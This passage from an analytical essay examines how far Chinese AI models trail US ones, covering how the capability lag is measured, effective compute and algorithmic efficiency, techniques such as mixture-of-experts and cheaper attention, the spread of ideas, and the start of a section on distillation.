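The Chinese government could lengthen these delays. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals. If it restricted only the publication of weights, companies could still offer their models online, and the lag would grow only for open-weight models. If it delayed all releases, China would appear further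 behind than it was.

### Why the lag jumps

The measured lag would be uneven even if every company released its models immediately. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, the lag was 3.3 months on 25 July 2025, when Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3-235B, and then grew by a day each day, reaching 8.5 months at the end of the year. Chinese companies released four more leading models in that time (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2), but these didn't reduce the lag because none came within a point of o3.

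A new US model usually has no immediate effect on the lag. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it set a clear US record, but the lag grew by only one day that day because the best Chinese score had not changed.

The measured lag therefore depends on when someone measures it. Suppose each leading Chinese model is four months behind on release, and the next one follows four months later. The lag then rises from four months to eight before dropping back, and averages six. Press coverage tends to come on release day, when the lag is shortest. Before Kimi K3, US companies and policymakers had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. The day after the model was announced, Axios ran a headline saying that the US lead was gone.

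A second problem is that a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as a US one. An analyst can start counting from the next US model above it, from the next one below it, or from the date when a trend line fitted to US models reached its score. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025 with an ECI of 139.7, shows how much this matters:

| Method | Starting point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next US model above | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1.1 months |
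| Next US model below | o1-mini (12 September 2024) | 4.3 months |
| Fitted trend | 8 November 2024 | 2.4 months |

The trend here is a straight line through the Epoch AI scores of the four US record holders from o1-mini to o3. Measuring R1's lag from the release of o1, which scored above R1, tends to understate it, because US developers may have passed R1's level before that release. Measuring from the release of o1-mini tends to overstate the lag, because o1-mini scored below R1.

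scaling01 prefers fitted trends because they avoid both biases and show whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the shape of the line, and a line can hide a sudden change of pace. The line for R1 also uses two models that came out after it, so nobody could have drawn it in January 2025.

A fitted trend can give a longer lag than either of the other two methods. For Kimi K3 it gave 6.1 months, because the US trend line reached Kimi K3's preliminary score in January 2026, before any US model did.

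### Forecasts of a Chinese match for Mythos Preview

In July 2026, scaling01 used three trend lines to forecast when a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. The lag counts from the restricted launch on 7 April:

| Trend line | Central date | Lag | 90% range for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
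| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 months | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

The central dates cannot all be right. If Moonshot reached 161 in December, the best Chinese model would have reached it by then, not in March. The forecasts differ because scaling01 fitted each line to a different set of models. The company lines are fitted to fewer models, but the national line may lag if one company is improving unusually fast.

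The ranges are also too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. Epoch has not published an official ECI for the model. scaling01 derived the figure of 161 from Anthropic's version of the index, which uses unpublished benchmarks, and gave it a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, and that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

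scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, starting from Kimi K3's official score of 157.3, Moonshot would reach 158 in early August 2026, 161 in late October and 166 in March 2027.

No Chinese model appears to have matched Mythos Preview on a broad index by 5 December 2026. In June, Z.ai made the much narrower claim that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding security bugs, according to *Chinese AI lab says it can match Anthropic’s all-poweful Claude Mythos* (Mirchandani, 2026). In CAISI's later tests, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview in cybersecurity overall. Z.ai's chief executive had told Elon Musk that a "Mythos-class" GLM model would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

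Several newer models could be closer to US models. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September, narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and agent tasks. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 followed in November, according to Xinhua. Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) called the largest open-source model in the world.

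None of these models seems to have a published ECI of 161 or more. This is not yet evidence against the forecasts, because all three central dates are still to come and Epoch may take weeks to score a new model. If none of the models had reached Mythos Preview's level by 5 December, the lag on that date was almost eight months counted from 7 April, or more than nine counted from 24 February.

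## Why a compute lag becomes a shorter capability lag

Overfitting and release delays can each add a few months to the capability lag, but it would still be far shorter than the compute lag. Much of the difference would remain even with perfect measurements, because a Chinese developer that trains a model with as much compute as a US company used two years ago can use newer methods.

### Effective compute

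Better model designs, cleaner data and better training techniques raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A developer that doubles its efficiency can reach a capability level that would have taken twice as much compute with the old methods.

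Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute. Each year, the leader's training compute grows by a factor *g* and the efficiency of the best methods by a factor *e*, so the leader's effective compute grows by *g* × *e*. A follower uses the same methods as the leader but has *r* times less compute. Its backward-looking compute lag is still 12 × ln(*r*) / ln(*g*) months. For the capability lag, *ge* takes the place of *g*:

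capability lag = 12 × ln(*r*) / ln(*ge*)

With *r* = 10, *g* = 4.8 and *e* = 3, the compute lag is 17.6 months and the capability lag is 10.4 months. The leader used as much training compute 17.6 months ago as the follower uses now, but its methods were then about five times less efficient than today's. It reached the follower's current capability 10.4 months ago, when it used 3.9 times less compute than now and its methods were 2.6 times less efficient, a combined factor of ten.

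The follower may also be more efficient than the leader, for example because it has better engineers or trains on the leader's outputs. A threefold advantage would reduce the gap in effective compute from 10 to 3.3 and the capability lag to 5.4 months. The table shows how the results change with other values:

| *r* | *g* | *e* | Compute lag (months) | Capability lag, equal methods | Capability lag, threefold advantage |
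|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 3 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 6 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 10 | 17.6 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 3 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 25.2 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 33 | 4.8 | 3 | 26.7 | 15.7 | 10.8 |
| 33 | 4.8 | 10 | 26.7 | 10.8 | 7.4 |

The tenfold ratio matches Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, both early reasoning models. The 33-fold ratio is between Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

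The value of 4.8 for *g* comes from Epoch AI's January 2025 trend for the ten largest non-Chinese models, and 4.2 comes from its trend for the single largest. The lowest value, 3, is the yearly growth in OpenAI's compute spending according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, which gives 4 for Anthropic. Training compute may be growing faster than spending, because a dollar buys more computation each year.

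With equal methods, the capability lag is ln(*g*) / ln(*ge*) of the compute lag, whatever the value of *r*. If *g* is 4.8, that share is 59% when *e* is 3 and 41% when *e* is 10. Qwen3-Max's compute lag of 27 months would then become a capability lag of 16 or 11 months. Its measured capability lag is about six months, so newer methods explain between half and three quarters of the difference between the compute lag and the measured capability lag. Kimi K3's compute lag of 37 months on the US trend would become a capability lag of 22 or 15 months, still far above the four or five months measured on the ECI.

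### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate of *e* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

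Later estimates that include more recent models are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. To separate the two, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same methods, so the differences between them showed the effect of compute alone. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* had risen by 0.297 a year, so

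*e* = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which Llama generation *k* comes from. The first two generations give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Across all three, the uncertainty ranges from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

Their value of *k* also gives a capability lag without an estimate of *e*. Ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units on their scale, or about 9 ECI points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about eight months of progress, or between six and nine months across the three generations. The formula gives similar results for a tenfold gap if *e* is between 5 and 10.

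The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It tracked the least compute any model needed to reach a given score from 2023 to 2025. This requirement fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results were averaged. The paper's overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

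Other evidence points to smaller gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the fall in the price of running open models at a given level of performance, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found a threefold gain a year. This measures efficiency in using models rather than training them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Gundlach estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the gain is only about 1.6-fold at fixed data and model size.

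Much of this spread comes from differences in what the estimates include. The 1.6-fold figure excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. The 2024 estimate excludes everything developers do after pretraining, while MIRI's includes it. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch article, put the total at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

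The capability lag depends on how much less compute it takes to reach a capability level after someone else has reached it. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, so the higher estimates may suit a follower better. But training aimed at benchmarks would inflate those estimates, because a small model could match an older model's scores without matching its broader ability.

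### Gains that grow with scale

The formula assumes that an improvement helps large and small developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important improvements do not. They trained small models of two designs, the Transformer that modern language models use and the LSTM that came before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

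Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, their results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

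This favours the side with more compute. If new methods raise efficiency threefold a year at the leader's scale but only twofold at the follower's, then with *r* = 10 and *g* = 4.8 the capability lag is 12.2 months instead of 10.4, and the gap in effective compute widens by half every year.

The explanation as a whole has a more serious problem. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how the growing benefit of one old improvement can look like a steady stream of new ones. If the measured efficiency gains come mainly from using Transformers at larger scale, developers may have discovered few new methods in the past two years. A US company two years ago would then have had methods as good as a Chinese company has today. In the extreme case, *e* is 1, and the capability lag is as long as the compute lag.

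The extreme case is unlikely. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Gundlach and colleagues also used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP in their experiments, so applying their results to 2023 models means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. They did not test changes in data or any methods introduced after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

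### The largest models are not the most capable

So far, the leader in compute and the leader in capability have been the same developer. In 2025 they often were not. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with its September 2026 scores:

| US model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.8 |
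| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 146.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |

US developers have also achieved high scores with relatively little compute. GPT-5 scored 3 points higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was trained with about as much compute as the leading Chinese models of the time. It scored 3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used almost 80 times as much compute.

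Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI, though, used less compute on GPT-5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Comparing Qwen3-Max with GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 changes some versions of the compute lag a great deal and leaves another untouched:

| Measure for Qwen3-Max | Against the largest US model | Against the most capable US model |
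|---|---|---|
| Ratio of training compute | 33 | 4.4 |
| Backward-looking lag at 4.8-fold growth | 27 months | 11 months |
| Forward-looking lag at China's 2.9-fold growth | 40 months | 17 months |
| Time since a US model first passed it | 30 months | 30 months |

The last row stays the same because GPT-4 led in both compute and capability when it came out. The 11-month figure is too low because the training compute of the most capable US model grew about 1.6-fold a year, not 4.8-fold. It roughly tripled in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Alibaba was 30 months behind, but it needed only about four times as much compute to match OpenAI's best model.

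With *r* = 4.4 and *g* = 1.6, the formula gives a capability lag of 11 months if *e* is 3 and just over six months if *e* is 10. The second result is close to the lag measured for Qwen3-Max and requires no special Chinese advantage. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used 17 times less compute than GPT-5, which gives a lag of 12 months even if *e* is 10. For the formula to match its measured lag of five to nine months, DeepSeek would need to have been roughly three times as efficient as OpenAI.

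These results depend on the estimate for GPT-5, which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The mismatch may also have been temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably not repeat GPT-5's drop in training compute. A year later, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI with a score of 166. If GPT-6 Astra used more training compute than Grok 4 did, the most capable US model used at least 26 times as much as Kimi K3, based on the middle estimate for Kimi K3.

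### The jump from reasoning training

Reasoning training further weakened the link between compute and capability, because it raised scores sharply with little extra compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. Training compute rose by 18%, from 3.4 to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data rose from 133.1 to 139.7. At the rate Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, a gain that large would otherwise have taken about five times as much compute.

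By Epoch's day-by-day rule, the Chinese capability lag fell from more than four months to about one on the day R1 came out. But R1's compute lag was still 22 months, because its training compute was far below GPT-4's.

US companies made similar gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss cannot reflect this because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

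On some benchmarks, early reasoning models were as large an advance as the Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that the gain was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. Other skills improved less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no faster progress on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Models also began using more computation per answer at about the same time, so reinforcement learning may not account for all the gains on other benchmarks.

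A follower with little compute could take this step because reinforcement learning was at first a small part of training. As developers use more compute for it, the side that has more should regain its advantage.

### Where the formula fails

Steady growth is the least realistic assumption. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. Pretraining has been uneven too. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the decline became seven times as steep in February 2026. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once.

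Such a burst can shorten the measured lag without helping the follower. In the original example, the leader's effective compute grows 14.4-fold a year, so a tenfold gap is a lag of 10.4 months. If the leader had improved twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same gap would be a lag of 5.2 months.

Developers' methods also differ in efficiency at any given time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, by one of Epoch's comparisons, matched it with about five times less compute. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Many estimates of *e* do not account for such differences. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

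The compute used after pretraining is mostly unknown, and it could change *r*. Suppose the leader uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, while the follower uses a tenth of the leader's amount for pretraining and a thirtieth for reinforcement learning. The leader's total is then 15 times the follower's, and the capability lag rises from 10.4 to 12.2 months with the original values of *g* and *e*.

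## Efficiency gained in China and ideas copied from US laboratories

Newer methods shorten the capability lag even if Chinese and US developers are equally efficient, but for some models they don't fully explain why the lag is so short. By the formula linking efficiency to months, DeepSeek would have had to be about three times as efficient as OpenAI for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to score as it did. If US training compute kept growing 4.8-fold a year after Grok 4, and methods improve three- to tenfold a year, Kimi K3's five-month lag implies that Moonshot was 25 to 40 times as efficient as the US leaders. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that the most capable US models used less compute than the trend suggests. A smaller Chinese advantage is plausible, though, and Chinese developers have published many techniques for saving compute.

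### Using only part of the model

A language model is a stack of layers. Most layers have an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In nearly every layer of Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more experts process every token. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the model's capacity grows with the whole pool of experts, while the arithmetic grows only with those the router selects.

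Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, so training it takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Using all the parameters would take 27 times as many. The real saving is much smaller, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would also be more capable.

A fairer test keeps compute fixed and varies the number of experts. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot did this while designing Kimi K2 and found that adding experts consistently lowered the model's prediction error, or loss. Moonshot therefore gave Kimi K2 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and kept the number active at eight.

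Having more experts also adds delays that a count of operations doesn't include. The experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and one overloaded expert can leave other chips idle. Moonshot halved the size of the data that Kimi K3 sends to its experts. DeepSeek-V3 balances the load by adjusting each expert's score in fixed steps, and Moonshot replaced this with a direct calculation of the right adjustment. These changes mainly raise utilisation, so they save chip-hours more than FLOP.

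### Cheaper attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. It forms a "query" for the new token, matches it against a "key" for each earlier token, and adds up the earlier tokens' "values", weighted by how well their keys match. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep all the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache.

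DeepSeek's first remedy, multi-head latent attention (MLA), stores one short vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. Kimi K3 uses a version of MLA in some of its layers. By codepointer's count, each of these layers stores 576 numbers per token, while ordinary attention would store 24,576, about 43 times as many.

For DeepSeek-V4, the company also reduced the number of stored entries. Some layers store a quarter as many entries and others 1/128 as many, according to *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026). The layers that store a quarter as many then read only the entries that seem most relevant. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that with a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs.

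Linear attention goes further and removes the growing cache altogether. It weights each earlier value *v* by the plain product of the query *q* and the key *k*, which allows a rearrangement:

Σ (*q* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = *q*ᵀ *S*, where *S* = Σ *k*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

The matrix *S* does not depend on the query, so the model can add each token to *S* as it arrives and discard that token's key and value. In Kimi K3, *S* has 128 rows and 128 columns for each attention unit, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

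But a matrix of fixed size can't reliably return an exact detail from far back in the text. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, lets old information fade and removes what an earlier, similar key had stored before it writes the new value. Moonshot still used MLA in 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, with linear attention in the other 69. Because the MLA layers' memory grows as the text gets longer, the mixture always needs at least about a quarter of the memory of a model with MLA throughout. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, it needs more memory than that model.

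### Savings in training and savings in use

Only some of these techniques reduce the compute used for training:

| Technique | What it saves | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Operations needed to reach a given loss | Training and use |
| Muon optimiser | Operations needed to reach a given loss | Training |
| MLA | Memory for earlier tokens | Use |
| DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention | Operations and memory on long texts | Use |
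| Linear attention | Operations and memory on long texts | Use |

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. *Kimi K2* describes Moonshot experiments in which the optimiser Muon did substantially better than AdamW, the usual choice, with the same compute and model size.

DeepSeek-V4's 27% figure is for running the finished model on a very long text, so it does not mean that DeepSeek trained the model with about a quarter of the usual compute. Developers do most of their training on much shorter texts, where attention is a smaller part of the work. Moonshot began training Kimi K3 on sequences of 8,000 tokens and used sequences of 256,000 to a million only near the end of pretraining, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens anyway.

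Reducing the compute needed to run a model can still improve its capability. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate long answers, so more efficient generation allows more training on the same chips. A reasoning model can also think for longer with the same compute, and may score higher. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this as a main reason for redesigning attention. Both effects help a developer with few chips, but estimates of pretraining compute don't include them.

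### Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3*, describes an improvement of about 2.5-fold in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2 from changes in design, training methods and data combined.

To measure the efficiency gain, Moonshot first searched again for the best batch size, learning rate, model shape and ratio of training data to parameters, because these change with a model's design. This makes the comparison fairer, since settings chosen for one design can make another look worse than it is. Moonshot then compared how the two models' loss falls with compute, on text kept out of the training data. Kimi K3's methods reached the same loss with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP, Neurohive reports.

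The figure is Moonshot's own, but outside tests suggest that one component works: Attention Residuals, Moonshot's technique for letting a layer draw selectively on earlier layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on a Russian and English model, reports that the technique lowered the loss of models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised their scores on a knowledge test by about 3 points.

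The 2.5-fold figure compares Moonshot with itself a year earlier, so even if it is exactly right, it does not show that Moonshot is more efficient than US companies. The best-known estimate of the industry's progress in pretraining is a little under threefold a year, so a gain of 2.5-fold is about average. Loss also leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

Moonshot seems to have gained more from using more compute than from better methods. On the middle estimate, it used 6.4 times as much compute for Kimi K3 as for Kimi K2. Combined with a 2.5-fold gain from better methods, this gives a 16-fold rise in effective compute. Moonshot therefore roughly kept pace with a US developer whose compute grew 4.8-fold and whose methods improved threefold over the same year, which would have given a 14.4-fold rise.

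### Comparing efficiency across countries

Comparing the efficiency of US and Chinese developers directly requires both a compute estimate and a capability score. Two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 provide a useful reference. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much training compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored 9 points higher on the ECI. The Llama models gained about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which would imply a similar gap of 10 points.

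By the same rule, DeepSeek was about four times as efficient as OpenAI a month later, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 4 points higher than gpt-oss-120b with slightly less compute. Compared with GPT-5, it was about five times as efficient. Qwen3-Max scored only 3 points higher than gpt-oss-120b with three times as much compute, which makes Alibaba slightly less efficient than OpenAI, although the estimate for Qwen3-Max is speculative.

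DeepSeek's advantage is smaller in a later comparison. Eight and a half months after GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched its score with about a seventh of the compute. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, progress over that period explains a factor of five, and DeepSeek's remaining advantage is only 1.3-fold. If they become three times more efficient each year, the remaining advantage is about 3-fold.

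DeepSeek therefore probably got more capability from each FLOP than OpenAI, by a factor between just over one and five, but not every Chinese company did. These calculations are rough, and the error in the GPT-5 compute estimate could be larger than the whole advantage. Any gain from training on US models' outputs or training for particular benchmarks also counts as efficiency here.

### How ideas spread

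Ideas are easiest to trace when they spread through papers. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Kimi K3 uses DeepSeek's MLA and builds on DeepSeek's methods for dividing and balancing experts. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) points out that Kimi K3 also resembles DeepSeek-V4 in how its developers combined several specialist models into one. DeepSeek trained V4 with the Muon optimizer, which other researchers had published in 2024 and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had tested at larger scale. Both companies use the Transformer design, which Google researchers published in 2017.

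A paper leaves out some of what a rival needs to reproduce a model. Tim Rots's reimplementation of Kimi K3 matched the published parameter counts, but Rots's notes on the project, *Kimi K3*, list nine design settings that the main table in Moonshot's report does not specify. According to the notes, no benchmark score can be reproduced either, because Moonshot's training data is private. A rival can therefore copy the design but must still collect and test its own data.

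US companies publish much less about their best models, so followers rely more on researchers who change jobs, on gossip and on public clues. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did.

Epoch gives an example from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. A small academic team knew the broad outline of its design but few details, and within seven months they built a program that scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch estimates that the academics used about half as much training compute as DeepMind.

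### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models show how quickly an idea can reach China. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and released the full model in December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement. DeepSeek's developers knew that reinforcement learning could produce a model of this kind, but OpenAI had not published the method.

DeepSeek also developed its own techniques. In one, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each compares with the group's average. DeepSeek therefore doesn't need to train a second model to predict how well each answer will do. Epoch AI counts GRPO and MLA among DeepSeek's notable inventions.

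The tenfold gap in training compute between o1 (4 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and R1 (4 × 10²⁴) is speculative, because Epoch AI's figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for later training. Even if those assumptions hold, the ratio could be from 2.5 to 12.5, given Epoch's range for GPT-4o.

Most of this difference existed before DeepSeek copied anything from o1. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, had already scored higher on the ECI than GPT-4o with at most about a third of the compute. OpenAI's example helps explain why DeepSeek had a reasoning model so soon, but not why DeepSeek used so much less compute for training.

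US companies could copy OpenAI too. Epoch AI mentions hearing that Anthropic had reproduced o1's approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. If so, Anthropic was much faster than DeepSeek, even though Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out a month after R1. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so both companies were further behind OpenAI than these dates suggest.

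### Can a follower make up a tenfold gap?

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI argues that neither inventing techniques nor copying them is likely to make up for having a tenth of the compute. A technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so one that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

Epoch doubts that Chinese laboratories make up for having less compute by inventing better methods. Testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas work better at larger scale, so laboratories with more compute can try more ideas and gain more from those that work. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed large Transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Junior researchers also earn more at the leading US laboratories, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

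Copying has a similar limit, because leaders can also copy followers, and Chinese companies make this easier by publishing their designs and weights. Even if a follower understood a new model on the day of release, it might need three months to train its own, while the leader moved ahead. It would still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on those than on final training runs. Epoch also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by only 2 to 3%, but market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, so this is weak evidence.

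The argument is convincing about drawing level with the leaders, but staying a few months behind them is much easier. The formula for the capability lag assumes that the follower has the leader's current methods, and copying makes that roughly true. In the earlier example of a tenfold gap, with methods improving threefold a year, the capability lag was 10.4 months. It would be 12 months if each method took four months to reach the follower, and 15 months if it took a year. The spread of ideas therefore keeps the capability lag short without giving Chinese developers an advantage in efficiency.

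### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some analysts think a shortage of chips made Chinese developers more inventive. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Fortune that Chinese developers found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while US laboratories had at first relied on "throwing more compute at an inefficient technique". *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also quotes an estimate from the measurement company Larridin that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models.

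Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. A failed training run costs a company with huge runs many times more than it costs a smaller rival, so the larger company may prefer proven methods. The smaller one has a strong reason to try a risky design that could save a lot of compute.

Moonshot's design choices fit this explanation. It gave Kimi K2 64 attention heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3, to reduce the compute it needs to run on long texts. Moonshot was still short of chips in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 forced it to pause new subscriptions.

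But this evidence is mostly about the cost of using models and does not show that scarcity made training more efficient. Nobody can observe what the same engineers would have invented with more chips, and US companies also build efficient models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If scarcity were the main cause of efficiency, Alibaba should also have had an advantage over OpenAI in 2025, unless Alibaba's larger resources spared it the same pressure.

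Chinese developers do not treat efficiency as a substitute for scale. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's researchers argue in their report on Kimi K3 that open models will fall further behind the best closed ones if they stay at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot more than tripled the number of active parameters between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek cut the cost of use again with its September model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the new design as a starting point for further scaling.

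## Training on the outputs of US models

Part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency advantage over OpenAI may come from distillation, which means training a model on text written by a stronger model. US companies and government agencies allege that Chinese developers distill US models on a very large scale. Distillation probably lets a trailing developer reach a given capability with a few times less training compute, which could shorten its capability lag by several months.

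### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. In the strict sense of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". Suppose the teacher continues "The weather tomorrow will be" with "sunny" 60% of the time, "warm" 30% and "wet" 10%. Training then adjusts the student to minimise

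loss = −Σ *p*_T(*v*) ln *p*_S(*v*)

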